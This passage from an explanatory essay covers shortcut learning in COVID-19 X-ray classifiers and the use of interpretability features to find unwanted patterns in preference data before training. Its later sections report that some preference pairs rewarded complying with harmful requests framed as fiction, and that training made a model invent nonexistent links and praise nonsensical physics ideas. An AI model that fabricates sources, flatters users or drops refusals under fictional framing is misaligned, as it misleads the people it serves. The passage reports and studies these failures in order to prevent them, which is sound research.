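| Better matched | 1,596, from several hospitals in the Valencia region | 96,270, from one hospital in Valencia |

Networks trained on the first dataset did well on new pictures from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the better-matched dataset had the same problem, doing well on new pictures from the same sources but poorly on the other dataset.

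DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations. Simpler networks had the same problem, so an overly complex architecture wasn't the cause. Some patients with COVID-19 have no visible signs of it on an X-ray, which could have made the Valencian positives harder to recognise. But performance still dropped when the researchers counted X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted such signs.

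The Valencian dataset was better matched than the first, but still not fully matched. Its negative X-rays came from one hospital and its positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases. Janizek adds that changing the architecture made little difference, while changing and improving the data made a large difference. The study is therefore evidence against this one attempt at matching rather than against choosing data carefully.

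### How inspection exposed the shortcuts

DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a network's score. Some maps highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. Others highlighted the corners of the picture, the diaphragm or the markers that technicians add to show left and right. A saliency map shows which pixels are important, but a person has to work out why.

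The researchers also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse. These networks changed the opacity of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but also altered the markers and the edges of the X-rays. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered X-rays to the opposite class, so the changes included most of what the classifiers were using. The researchers couldn't measure the effect of each change separately, because the generative networks altered many things at once.

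To test the effect of the markers alone, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray by about a million and divided the odds for the positive one by about 280. As a control, they replaced 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive X-ray's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative X-ray's score more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures come from individual X-rays, so they don't show the average effect, but they do show that medically irrelevant details could change the output greatly.

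Testing a network at a new hospital would not reveal every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back, even in images from other hospitals. If either variable is related to COVID-19 at both the training and test hospitals, a network can use it and still pass the test. The researchers conclude that real signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. This is plausible, since half of that performance disappeared on new data, but they did not measure how much of the remainder came from shortcuts.

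### Variables nobody thought of

A curator can control only the variables they have thought of. Matching X-rays by region removes some differences between hospitals, but not differences in equipment, positioning or markers. The researchers who used generated faces could control only what their generator could vary. They suggest that newer generators, which can produce faces with hair, could be useful in future research.

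Checking the data for known shortcuts has the same limitation. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness. If a classifier can separate positive X-rays from negative ones, the dataset contains the shortcut it detects. The classifiers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early dataset made by computer scientists, but none of the shortcuts they tested for in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets could still contain shortcuts that nobody has built a detector for.

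*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that collecting more X-rays doesn't necessarily help either. New X-rays from the same sources will repeat the differences between those sources.

### From a curated network to one trained on everything

An explanation of a network trained on curated data may not hold for a network trained on the original data. Suppose a developer trains a network on shapes in random colours and shows that it ignores colour. Another network, trained on the original pictures, where most circles were red, may still rely mainly on colour. The first result shows only that the task can be done without colour.

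Adding a task can also change how a network represents the original one. Hermann and Lampinen trained some networks to report an easy variable, some a hard one and some both. The representations in the networks trained on both were most similar to those in the networks trained on the easy variable alone, so the networks trained only on the hard variable were a poor guide to the combined ones. Hermann and Lampinen also found that a trained network's representations were more similar to those of an untrained network than to those of a network trained on a different task.

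Even comparisons between training methods may not hold when the dataset changes. *The Model Organism Lottery* repeated three methods for training a model to mention submarines, using regenerated data. The new models were consistently harder to interpret, but by very different amounts, which changed the ranking of the methods. A developer looking for the most interpretable method might therefore choose a different one depending on the dataset.

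A network trained on curated data can still provide a hypothesis about the network trained on everything, but researchers have to test that hypothesis on the second network. For example, if the first network represents shape along a particular set of directions, they can look for a similar set in the second and intervene on it.

### Using a model to inspect its training data

Inspection is still not a complete substitute for data design. A probe needs a named variable, just as a filter does. In a 2021 article from the Allen School, the X-ray researchers' department at the University of Washington, Janizek warns that a network may appear to behave well on a few X-rays, and that the problems become clear only across many. Méloux and colleagues also found that several explanations of one network can pass the same causal test.

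Restricting the training data leaves fewer variables to test, and inspecting a model can show what to change in the data. Patterning uses measurements of a model's internal structure to decide what to change. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, uses a model's activations to look for unwanted patterns in data before training on it.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to preference data, in which each prompt comes with a chosen answer and a rejected one. Training makes the model more likely to give answers like the chosen one. The researchers ran an 8-billion-parameter language model on the answers and used a sparse autoencoder to break its activations into features. They grouped features that tended to occur together, then calculated a score u for each pair of answers. A positive u means that a group of features appeared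 more in the chosen answer than in the rejected one.

They also grouped the pairs by subject and calculated

Δ = (average u within the subject) − (average u elsewhere).

Suppose the features are about refusing a request. If u averages −0.3 for prompts about fictional crimes and 0.1 for other prompts, Δ is −0.4, which suggests that training will weaken refusals for prompts about fictional crimes. Subtracting the average for other prompts corrects for general differences, such as chosen answers being longer and so containing more features. The researchers kept a result only if Δ had the same sign in both halves of the data.

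The researchers tested the method on Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs, by predicting how training would change the features in the model's answers. Their predictions for the whole dataset closely matched the changes they measured (R² = 0.9). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58), perhaps because such prompts often made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data. The predictions and measurements both came from the same autoencoder, so these scores would miss any pattern it failed to represent. But the researchers also checked the model's behaviour and found, as predicted, that training had lowered its score on a safety test.

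Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes some of the patterns in more detail. In some pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful request because the prompt presented it as fiction. Other pairs rewarded links to authoritative-looking pages, and after training the model produced many links that didn't exist. In one group, the prompts requested fan fiction in which fish die from the smell when characters pass gas in a pond, and the chosen answers contained the scene while the rejected ones were polite refusals.

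A developer would probably not have thought to filter for that last pattern in advance. With this method, they only have to recognise it as unwanted when they see it. This only partly solves the problem of unknown variables, because the model has to represent the pattern, the autoencoder has to detect it and a person has to notice it.

Finding a pattern also doesn't guarantee that a developer can remove it. Bhalla and colleagues planted unwanted traits in 5 per cent of the prompts in the data, including a habit of mentioning goblins, which then appeared in about half of the model's answers on one set of test prompts. They tried four remedies:

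- filtering out the individual tokens that expressed the trait
- subtracting a score for the trait from the training reward
- steering the model's activations towards the trait during training
- adding a prompt that asked for the trait during training

The last two methods make the trait likely from the start, so the model has less to learn from answers that contain it. All four methods reduced the planted traits to some extent, although token filtering was less reliable for diffuse traits such as overconfidence. For the naturally occurring patterns, Goodfire reports that its methods only partly reduced the invented links and the model's praise for nonsensical physics ideas.

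Goodfire sells tools of this kind and is building the method into Silico, its platform for developers, so it has a commercial interest in these results. Independent tests on other datasets would make the results more convincing.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues that developers can't reliably guess every unintended correlation in advance. It also acknowledges that the company's own tools need work. Sparse autoencoders look for straight directions, while networks often represent variables along curved surfaces, and the meaning of a model's components can drift during training. Using interpretability tools to shape a model may also make them less trustworthy for checking it afterwards, so the essay suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Developers who use a model to choose its training data could do the same, because an autoencoder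 that missed a pattern when filtering the data may miss it again when they inspect the trained model.
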